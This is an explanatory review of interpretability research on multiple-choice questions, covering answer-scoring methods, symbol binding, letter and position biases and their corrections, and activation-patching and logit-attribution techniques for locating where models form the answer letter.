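# Using multiple-choice questions to locate answers inside language models: methods, failures and limits

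## What a multiple-choice prompt asks of a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Interpretability research tries to explain how the numbers inside the network produce its output. In a small part of this research, researchers give a model a question with a few labelled options, the model outputs a letter, and they search the network for the place where the letter, or the choice behind it, first appears. This search is called *localisation*. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that answer without writing out any reasoning. A few results come from models with 70 billion parameters.

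### The parts of the prompt

A *formatted multiple-choice question* labels each option with a symbol and asks the model to output one of those symbols. The example below follows the pattern of the colour questions that Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues built for this kind of study in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024).

```
Question: A cup is green. What colour is the cup?
A. white
B. green
C. black
D. pink
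Answer:
```

The question deliberately contains its own answer. A model needs no knowledge of cups to get it right and only has to find "green" in the list and output the letter beside it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also replaced the names of the objects with "this object", because a model may have learned in training that bananas are yellow. Researchers also use real exam questions in the same layout, mainly from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and from ARC, a set of school science questions.

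The letters A to D are the *answer symbols*, and the words beside them are the *option contents*. The newline that ends each option is the *option boundary*, and several of the findings concern it. The last token of the prompt, here the colon after "Answer", is the *answer position*. The model's answer is whatever it predicts will come next.

A *token* is the unit in which a model reads text, such as a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a newline. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens, so the "B" in the list of options may not match the "B" of the answer. *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), puts a space before every label so that the two match. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with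 an opening bracket after "Answer:" because the model otherwise spread its prediction over several near-identical versions of the letter.

### From the prompt to a letter

The models in question are all transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves the rest in place, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. In the notation of Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, slightly simplified, the residual stream $r$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

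$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's MLP.

An *attention head* carries information from one position to another. For example, a head at the colon can put most of its attention weight on the "B" three lines up and copy information from there into the colon's residual stream. Separate weights determine which positions a head attends to and what it writes, and researchers can change either one alone. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what the residual stream already holds there. The colon itself contains no information about cups, colours or letters, so everything the model has about them at that position arrived through attention heads.

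After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the answer position and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers added, so if the scale of the normalisation is held fixed, the logit for "B" is also a sum. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads added to the correct letter's logit compared with those of the other three letters.

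Under *causal masking*, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. When the model processes the symbol "B" in the example, it has already processed the question and "A. white", but not "green", so the residual stream at "B" cannot hold a verdict on option B. That verdict can form at "green" at the earliest, or at the newline after it. The state at the next symbol, "C", can carry a trace of whether option B was right, and Wong and colleagues found such a trace in plots of the activations (the vectors and component outputs that a model computes on a given prompt). The model cannot compare all four options until it reaches "pink".

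The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. If the question comes after the options, the model processes "green" before it has processed the question. The forum post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* used this to test whether models answer by marking each option as right or wrong when they process it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6% of easy ARC questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the question last, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both cases. So the model can choose the right letter without marking the options this way. The test doesn't show whether it also marks them when the question comes first, since the same heads could be involved in both methods.

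### Two ways of scoring

Researchers can score the answer in two ways, and the results differ more than one might expect.

In *symbol scoring*, the researcher runs the model only once, on the whole prompt above, and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the answer position. The most probable of the four counts as the answer, even if the model gives some unrelated token a higher probability.

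With *text scoring*, often called the cloze method, the model receives the question without the list of options. The researcher puts each option's text after "Answer:" in a separate run and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Long answers get lower probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers usually correct the score by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing the answer's probability with its probability without the question. These corrections can favor different options. Gu and colleagues point out that the method has no proper way to handle an option such as "none of the above".

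Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue that text scoring mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as English. They tested this by adding random capitals to the options given to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points under text scoring and by 1.3 points under symbol scoring. This is fairly convincing evidence for Codex, but symbol scoring helps only a model that can use the symbols. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Codex scored 83.0% by symbol and at best 65.6% by text. GPT-3, the model OpenAI built Codex from, scored 41.4% by symbol and at best 57.4% by text.

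Scoring the answer texts instead of their symbols can greatly change a model's apparent ability. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on the harder ARC questions: 60.2% from a source that scored texts and 78.6% from one that scored symbols. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) evaluated every model both ways and kept the better result.

Localisation studies nearly always use symbol scoring, which puts the whole answer into one token at a known position. Text scoring spreads the answer over several runs and never shows the model the options together.

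### Symbol binding

GPT-3 can fail to link an option's letter to its content. Robinson and colleagues asked it a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and its most probable answer was "A", for pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, GPT-3 still answered "A", which now meant French beans.

They introduced the term *multiple choice symbol binding* for the ability that GPT-3 lacked here, and they measured it by consistency. For a question with four options, they ran the model on all 24 possible orders, noted which option content it chose each time, and calculated the share of orders in which it made its most frequent choice. A model that always outputs "A" picks each content in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 25%. A model that picks the same content in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

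Later work uses "symbol binding" for the step inside the model that connects the content of the chosen option to the symbol that labels it. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the term this way. So do Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, where they attribute models' preference for particular letters or positions mainly to weak binding. The two senses are close but not identical. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess the first option every time, which looks like a binding failure on the consistency measure even if the model could have labelled a real choice correctly. Below, "symbol binding" means the internal step.

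### What there is to find

A researcher who looks for "the answer" inside a model may be looking for any of three things. One is a *correctness signal* for each option, which would make the model's state at "green", or at the newline after it, differ from its state at "white". Another is the *position of the chosen option*, in this case second in the list. The third is the *symbol to output*, "B". In an ordinary prompt the second option is always B, so a state that encodes the position can't be distinguished from one that encodes the letter. Changing the labels or the order makes it possible to tell them apart.

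| Options as printed | Position of "green" | Symbol to output |
|---|---|---|
| A. white, B. green, C. black, D. pink | second | B |
| A. green, B. white, C. black, D. pink | first | A |
| Q. white, Z. green, R. black, X. pink | second | Z |
| C. white, A. green, D. black, B. pink | second | A |

If an activation is the same for the first, third and fourth prompts but different for the second, it follows the position. If it is the same for the second and fourth, which share only the letter "A", it follows the symbol. If it never changes, it may follow the word "green".

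The separation also appears in real models. Wong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to identify the correct option in ordinary prompts. They then shuffled the labels, as in the last row of the table, and applied the same classifiers without retraining. At the newline after the final option, the classifiers still identified the correct option's position but not its letter. Close to where the model answers, they identified the letter but not the position. Whether "the model has the answer" after the last option therefore depends on whether "the answer" means the position or the letter.

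### Why researchers use the format, and what it adds

Free text is hard to study because a model can express the same answer in many ways. A multiple-choice question with four options has only four possible answers, so a researcher can follow their logits from layer to layer. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions for this reason to examine models' decisions layer by layer.

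The format also makes it easy to write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which matters for experiments that insert an activation from one run into another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use such pairs in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because the inserted value is then one that the component produces on some prompt, unlike random noise or a zero. They warn that the second prompt largely determines what the experiment tests. A pair that differs in the order of the options tests something different from a pair that differs in the labels. Sun and colleagues kept the question, labels and order fixed and replaced a neutral sentence with a persuasive passage for a wrong option, so any change of answer had to come from the passage.

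Besides solving the problem, a model given a multiple-choice prompt has to recognise that it should output a symbol and find the right one, which Wong and colleagues call a "meta-task". A wrong letter may come from either part, which makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family got 26% on MMLU by symbol, about what guessing would give, and 32% by text. Lieberum and colleagues then tried a synthetic test that required no knowledge, only finding the letter of a given token. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters did no better than chance, but the 70-billion-parameter model did. Their study of Chinchilla's attention heads covers only this letter-finding part and leaves the retrieval of knowledge to future work.

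### Readable and used

If a classifier can tell from the activations at a newline which option the model will choose, that information is *readable* there. It is *used* only if the model's output depends on it, which the classifier's success does not show. The classifier may have picked up a by-product of the computation or something that only correlates with the choice. To show that the information is used, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

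Wong and colleagues used classifiers to read activations and also replaced parts of the activations at the same places. After the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning position with high accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing the part of the activation they read with the matching part from another prompt hardly changed the letter scores. The same replacement at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. Sun and colleagues give a clearer example of information that a model uses. They found a few attention heads, including one in layer 17 of a Llama 3 model, that copy whichever option they attend to. Redirecting these heads' attention can change the model's answer.

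Negative results are harder to interpret. Wiegreffe and colleagues caution that converting activations directly into scores for vocabulary tokens, a common way of reading them, can miss information stored in another form. Similarly, an edit may have no effect because it changed too little of what the model relies on.

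## Choosing questions and checking that the model can use the format

Before looking for where a model forms its answer, a researcher has to check that the model can use the multiple-choice format. A model that outputs "A" whatever the options are has no mechanism for turning a choice into a letter. A search may find components that affect the letter, but they will only explain why the model keeps outputting "A".

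### Separating the format from the knowledge

A low score on an exam benchmark doesn't show that a model can't use the multiple-choice format, because the model may lack the knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 when they scored three sizes of Chinchilla model on MMLU, both by answer letter and by answer text. Each prompt began with five solved examples (a *five-shot* prompt; a *zero-shot* prompt has none).

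| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The gap at 7 billion parameters, where the letter score is no better than guessing, suggests that this model had a little knowledge it couldn't express as a letter. Under text scoring, which doesn't use the letters, the 70-billion-parameter model still led by 33 points, so poor symbol binding probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

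The synthetic letter-finding test shows the failure more directly. Each question gave a word fragment, such as "concent", and asked which of four options matched it. The two smaller models had a loss (the average negative log probability of the correct letter) of ln 4, or about 1.39, which is what a model gets by giving each letter a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but not which one to choose, so a high combined probability on the four letters is not evidence that a model can use them.

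Lieberum and colleagues suspected that only their largest model could use the multiple-choice format because such questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that some newer models, including a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, were good enough at the format to study, which supports this explanation.

### A test that needs no knowledge

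Wiegreffe and colleagues selected their models partly with a task they call Copying Colors from Context, or *Colors*. Each question contains its own answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and the three wrong options are random colours. The researchers first asked the questions without options, and every model gave the right colour every time. A failure on the multiple-choice version must therefore come from the format.

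The test set has 105 items. Each item appears in 12 prompts, one for every combination of the correct colour's four possible positions and three sets of symbols (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), which makes 1,260 prompts in all. The researchers averaged accuracy over the four positions for each set of symbols and reported the lowest of the three averages.

The rotation matters most for a model that always outputs "A". Suppose the correct colour happened to be first in 60 of the 105 items. Without rotation, this model would score 57% and appear to have some skill. With rotation, it gets each item four times, with the correct colour first only once, so it answers 105 of 420 prompts correctly, or 25%. It is also worth checking accuracy at each position separately, because the average can hide a weakness. A model that is always right when the answer is A, B or C but right only 20% of the time when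 it is D still averages 80%.

Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on Colors but much worse on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the best continuation of a short text. Their errors there are probably due to the difficulty of the questions. Most of the models, though not all, could also use Q/Z/R/X, which rarely labels options in ordinary text. (Some models process such symbols differently inside, which a later section covers.)

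The task can also show when a model learns the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on saved copies of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from different points in training. Accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. Copies that passed still did badly on the harder benchmarks. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the correct letter usually had the highest logit of the four, but by a small margin that grew much larger with further training. An early copy would therefore pass an accuracy check even though a small change to its activations might flip the answer.

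Passing Colors doesn't guarantee that a model binds symbols well on real questions, so the task is more useful for ruling models out. The correct option repeats a word from the question, and a model could find the letter by matching the two occurrences without comparing the options.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Models that can use all the letters may still favour one of them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options. In one experiment they moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the models.

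| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

Each model scores best with the correct answer at a different letter, and the differences in score are large enough to change the models' ranking. Llama 30B is 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo when the options are in their original order, but 3 points ahead when every correct answer is A.

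Zheng and colleagues tested whether such models favour the letter itself or its place in the list. For each letter, they calculated the *recall*, which is the share of questions with that letter as the answer that the model gets right. They used the standard deviation of the recalls to measure the imbalance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5. It stayed almost the same, at 5.1, when they shuffled the labels so that "B" could stand beside any option in the list. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out the option instead. They conclude that the letters are the main cause of the imbalance.

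The first result is good evidence for this, because shuffling breaks the link between letter and position. The second is weaker, because removing the labels also changes what the model has to output. Position still had some effect, but it varied between models. Without labels, the imbalance nearly vanished in GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed large in Llama 30B. In two Llama 2 models it rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because their preferences for letter and position had partly cancelled each other out.

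Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, emphasize position more. They used the answer key to reorder the options and find the highest and lowest accuracy possible. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4's accuracy was normally 92.3%, and the gap between its highest and lowest accuracy was 13.1 percentage points. For the older InstructGPT, the gap on the same puzzles was 74.1 points. These gaps are worst cases, and an ordinary shuffle would change accuracy much less.

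Their explanation is that a model is often unsure between two or three options, and the order then determines its answer. Consistent with this, the gap grew with the error rate, and reordering also changed InstructGPT's answer on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's. Zheng and colleagues object that the study never separated the effect of an option's position from that of its letter. The objection seems right, because an option that moves to the end of the list also gets the last letter. The claim about uncertainty has better support. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for letter preferences, the answers that changed were mostly ones in which the model had little confidence.

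These preferences can mislead a localisation study. If an attention head raises the logit of "A" by the same amount on every prompt, and "A" is the correct answer to most of the questions, the head will seem to help the model find the correct answer. If each of the four letters is correct equally often, the head's average effect on the correct letter's logit equals its average effect on the logits of the other three.

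All of these measurements come from models released in 2022 and 2023. Even models of different sizes from one family showed no common pattern, so anyone starting a new study can't assume the results hold for newer models and has to measure the model they are using. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, and Wong and colleagues cite a conference paper from that year on measuring and reducing models' bias towards particular option symbols.

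### Tracing GPT-2's preference for "A"

GPT-2, a family of older OpenAI models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, is an extreme case. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested it on five sets of questions after removing every question whose correct answer was "A". GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) still answered "A" to at least 97.6% of the questions in each set, and GPT-2 Small did so for 32% to 63%, depending on the set.

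They looked for the cause mainly in the MLPs. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$m = \sum_n k_n v_n$$

where training sets the *value vectors* $v_n$ and the prompt determines the weights $k_n$. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives the tokens it favours. (This is *vocabulary projection*, also called the *logit lens*.)

Li and Gao first calculated how much more each layer's MLP added to the logit of "A" than to the logit of the correct letter. In GPT-2 Large, this difference was largest at layer 34. From that layer, they took the ten value vectors that contributed most and kept those that favoured "A" by more than 4 logits. One vector met this condition in all five sets, and the tokens it favoured most included "A", "An" and "Aires".

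They then edited the vector:

$$v \leftarrow v - W_U[\text{A}] + 8\,W_U[\text{correct letter}]$$

Here $W_U[\cdot]$ is the part of the output matrix for a given token. After the edit, GPT-2 Large answered between 96.7% and 100% of the questions correctly. Li and Gao describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but their notation suggests that the added term is the one for each question's correct letter. If so, the edit supplies the answer, and the accuracy is not evidence of what GPT-2 knows. They also used only questions that the model had wrongly answered with "A", so its accuracy before the edit was zero.

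The experiment does show that changing one vector in a late layer can determine which letter the model chooses. Li and Gao also found good evidence that the preference has little to do with the questions, since it persisted, especially in the two largest models, when they replaced the text with random characters or words. They had less success correcting it by swapping the attention weights that a head gave to "A" and to the correct letter. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the swap raised accuracy above 90% on a two-option task, but accuracy stayed below 28% on the other four sets.

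Li and Gao located a source of GPT-2's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Because GPT-2 fails at the format, their result can't show how a model binds symbols correctly.

### Scoring the text or adding examples

If a model fails the check, the simplest solution is to study a different one. If the researcher must use that model, several remedies exist, but each limits what they can claim.

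Scoring the option texts can show that a model has knowledge it can't express as a letter. However, researchers who use this method can look for knowledge of the answer but not for the step that produces the letter. Text scoring may also lower the accuracy of a model that can use the letters. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell when they removed the labels.

Solved examples at the start of the prompt often help. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that three examples made performance more consistent, particularly in models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). The benefit was limited for GPT-2, where Li and Gao report average accuracies of 23% to 47% with one example and 33% to 47% with two, depending on model size. Examples can also change which answer letters a model prefers. Llama 30B tended to avoid "C" when given no examples and favoured it when given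 five.

The examples also change the process under study. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the layers that mattered most differed with the number of examples, even where accuracy was similar. Olmo 7B Instruct put nearly all the probability on the predicted letter with three examples, but not without them. A result from three-shot prompts therefore needs a separate test on zero-shot prompts before it is applied to them. The letters in the examples matter too, since an attention head can copy from them. In the random draw that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, the correct answers to the three examples were in the first, second and third positions, so the fourth letter never appeared as an answer.

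### Correcting for the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues propose a correction called *PriDe*, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of a general preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, x^I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

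In this formula $q$ is the question, $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $x^I$ is the list of options in order $I$, and $o_{I(i)}$ is the content beside letter $d_i$ in that order. To estimate the preference, the researcher runs the question in several orders and averages the log probabilities of each letter:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, x^I)\Big)$$

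The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the orders used. Four rotations are enough for four options, because they place each option's content beside each letter once. The contents add the same amount to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the model's preference for particular letters. Dividing the observed probabilities by the prior and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the corrected probabilities.

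Take a question with two options whose correct answer is "green", and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Options as printed | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" |
|---|---|---|
| A. white, B. green | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A. green, B. white | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The model answers "A" both times. Averaging the logs is the same as taking the geometric mean, which gives √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.849 for "A" and √(0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.141 for "B". Rescaled, the prior is 0.857 for "A" and 0.143 for "B". Dividing the first order's probabilities by this prior gives 0.80 / 0.857 ≈ 0.93 for white and 0.20 / 0.143 ≈ 1.40 for green, or 40% and 60% after rescaling. The second order also gives 60% for green. So the model slightly favours green, but its bias towards "A" made it answer white in the first order.

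To save computation, Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply the average to the rest. This assumes that the preference is about the same for every question and doesn't depend on the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results suggest that this is only partly true, because the placement a model favours can vary with the question. Zheng and colleagues also saw slightly lower accuracy when they took the prior from a very different subject.

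PriDe changes only how the researcher reads the model's output. It subtracts a fixed amount from each letter's logit. If a researcher patches an activation and measures the change in the difference between two letters' logits, the fixed amounts cancel, so the correction does not affect the result. The correction does affect which questions count as correctly answered. A researcher who selects questions by the corrected answer and then examines the uncorrected model will include some on which the model outputs the wrong letter.

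### Training the model to use the letters

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes the model. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and found that training on the correct letters alone left a strong preference for some letters over others. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% on MMLU, but 65.7% when every correct answer was at A and 45.6% when every correct answer was at B.

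They then trained the models to output the letter together with the option's text and gave the letter extra weight. They also lowered the probability of false answers, made by pairing the text of a wrong option with a random letter. On MMLU, moving all the correct answers to one letter changed the smaller model's accuracy by an average of 7.7 points before this training and 2.7 points after it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average change fell from 3.8 to 3.0 points.

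Xue and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger symbol binding. Their evidence is that letter preference and consistency across all orders of the options moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the smaller model's letter preference fell by almost two thirds, while its consistency rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%. The training also discourages wrong choices as well as wrong binding, because some of the false answers pair a wrong option with its own letter.

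Any mechanism found after such training belongs to the fine-tuned model. The training may have created it, or it may have existed before in a weaker form. Running the same localisation on the original model can help determine which, although a model that fails the format may give no usable result.

### Studying only correct answers

Even when a model passes the format check, researchers usually leave out the questions it gets wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched activations only between two versions of a question when the model had answered both correctly. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well. This is reasonable because a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge, in which case it is unclear what the components should be doing. But the results describe only how the model works when it succeeds, and can't show whether the same components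 also produce its wrong answers.

Some correct answers will be due to chance. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions and picks at random whenever it can't identify the answer. It then identifies about 47% of the answers and gets another 13% right by chance, so more than a fifth of its correct answers are due to chance. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model gets right with the options in two different orders, and the random picks are independent, that share falls to about 7%. This rule also removes every question on which the model picks the same letter both times, because the correct letter differs between the two orders.

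Even among questions the model answers correctly, the gap between the correct letter's logit and the others varies. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the fully trained Olmo 7B, which does well on Colors, had smaller gaps between the letters' logits on harder datasets, even when it was right. A patch that flips the answer to a hard question may therefore leave the answer to an easy one unchanged, even though it changes the logits by the same amount.

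### Checklist before localisation

1. Ask the questions without options and see whether the model can produce the answers as text.
2. Run a copying task such as Colors, with the correct answer in every position and at least one unusual set of symbols.
3. Report accuracy for each position separately, and use equal numbers of correct answers at each letter.
4. Score the real questions by letter and by text. If only the text score is above chance, don't look for the mechanism that produces the letter.
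5. Record the usual logit gap between the correct letter and the next best one, so that the size of a later effect means something.
6. Use the same prompt for the checks and the localisation, including the number of solved examples and the letters of their answers.
7. State how many questions remain after selection, and repeat the main measurement on those that the model got wrong.

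## Finding the components that produce the answer letter

Once a model has passed the format checks, the search usually begins at the answer position, because the information that determines the letter must reach that position by the last layer. The position is also easy to match across prompts with options of different lengths.

Researchers use three methods at this position. *Vocabulary projection* converts an activation into token scores and shows which letter scores highest. *Direct-effect attribution* shows how much each component adds to a letter's logit. *Activation patching* shows whether the output changes when researchers replace an activation with one from another run. These methods often identify different components.

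### Two prompts with different answers

Patching needs two prompts with different correct letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues made each pair from a single question by moving the correct option, so that "green" might be first in one prompt and second in the other. They used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly.

Lieberum and colleagues instead paired two different questions. Their prompts differed in wording and length as well as in the correct letter, so a patch could carry over more than the choice of letter. But a patch that works between unrelated questions can't depend on details specific to one of them.

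With either kind of pair, patching can't detect a component whose output is the same on both prompts, because replacing that output with an identical one changes nothing. For example, a head that makes the model answer with a letter instead of a word may be essential, but patching will miss it if its output is the same on both prompts.

### From activations to letter scores

The researcher runs the model on a prompt and saves the residual stream at the answer position after every layer. They then normalise each saved vector and multiply it by the output matrix, as the model does after its last layer, to get the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the scores of the four letters across the layers, along with the highest score of any other token. The plot shows the layer at which the letters begin to outscore every other token.

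The same multiplication works for the output of a single head or MLP. Let $f(p)$ be a component's output at the answer position on prompt $p$, $\text{RMS}_p$ the scale by which the model normalises the final vector, and $W_U^{ABCD}$ the part of the output matrix for the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues calculate the component's direct effect on the four logits, and then subtract the average of the four:

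$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta(p) - \underset{A,B,C,D}{\text{mean}}\,[\Delta(p)]$$

Suppose a head adds 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2 to the logits of A, B, C and D. The average is 0.5, so the head's net effect is +0.9 on B and −0.3 on each of the others. An MLP that adds 2 to all four logits has a net effect of zero, because it doesn't change the differences between them.

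Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would give that MLP a large positive effect, since it makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues recommend using both versions for a full investigation. They used the four-letter version because they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over the others.

Direct effects take little compute, because a single run gives them for every component. The calculation treats the normalising scale as fixed. In Chinchilla, the scale stays roughly fixed when a researcher patches one component, but it may not if they set a component in the last few layers to zero, because those layers contribute most of the scale.

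### Patching step by step

A direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later components. Patching includes it. With one prompt whose answer is A and another whose answer is B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the A prompt and record the logits of the four letters.
2. Run it on the B prompt, record the logits, and save the activations at the answer position.
3. Run it on the A prompt again, but replace one activation at the answer position with the saved one. The later layers then run as usual.
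4. Record the new logits and see how far they have moved towards B.
5. Repeat for every layer, and then for smaller parts of the layers that matter.

Patching the residual stream after layer 20 replaces everything the first 20 layers have added at that position, while patching one attention head's output changes only that head's contribution. Researchers therefore tend to patch whole layers first, then the combined attention output and the MLP output separately, and finally single heads.

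The change in the logits after patching a component is that component's *total effect*. *Path patching* measures the component's effect on one later component. The researcher subtracts the earlier component's old output from the later component's input and adds the new output, leaving all other inputs unchanged.

### Faithfulness

The size of an effect in logits is hard to interpret alone, so researchers usually divide it by the difference between the two unpatched runs. This gives the patch's *faithfulness*:

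$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score. The clean run is the one the activation comes from, and the corrupted run is the one it is patched into, even if the "corrupted" prompt is an ordinary question. Suppose the logit of "B" is 12 in the clean run, 6 in the corrupted run and 10.8 after the patch. The faithfulness is (10.8 − 6) / (12 − 6) = 0.8, so the patch restores 80% of the difference between the two runs.

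The faithfulness depends on the choice of score. Suppose the logit of "A" is 6 in the clean run and 12 in the corrupted run, and the patch lowers it only to 10.8, which ties it with the logit of "B". If the score is the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A", the patch raises it from −6 to 0, halfway to its clean value of 6, so the faithfulness is only 0.5.

Faithfulness values for different components don't have to add up to 1, so a component with a faithfulness of 0.8 isn't necessarily responsible for 80% of the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched groups of neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions. The largest effect from patching a group together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the largest sum of effects from patching the MLPs in a group separately, depending on the size of the group.

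Researchers also calculate faithfulness for a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that is supposed to perform a task. They keep the circuit unchanged, replace the activations of everything else, and measure how much of the model's score is left. Mueller and colleagues point out that some people use this number to look for the components that help the model do the task, while others use it to look for every component that has an effect, including harmful ones. A circuit that leaves out the harmful components may have a faithfulness of 1.3, which is good for the first purpose and bad for the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure both the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows and the area between that curve and 1.

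### How the metric and the corruption change the result

Probabilities can't fall below zero, so measuring them may miss components that lower the correct answer's score. Zhang and Nanda show this with GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". An earlier study had found two heads that work against the correct name. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they measured probability. When they changed all the names and the probability fell to 0.0005, they missed both. They found both heads each time when they measured the difference between the two names' logits.

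The logit difference between two candidate answers cancels out anything that raises both equally, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it for this reason. But it doesn't show whether either candidate ranks near the top of the vocabulary. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the last layer raises the logits of all tokens, so it appears to have a large effect on the answer letters, but this effect disappears when the logits are converted to probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, partly because different models have different logit scales.

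Researchers also choose how to corrupt the prompt. Some add random noise to the vectors of the important words, and others swap the words for similar ones. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. The noise peak was two to five times higher across group sizes.

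Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On the John and Mary sentences, three heads that copy names normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the researchers added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% when the researchers had swapped the names instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda acknowledge that this evidence is only tentative, but it supports using two ordinary prompts rather than noise where possible, which the multiple-choice format makes easy.

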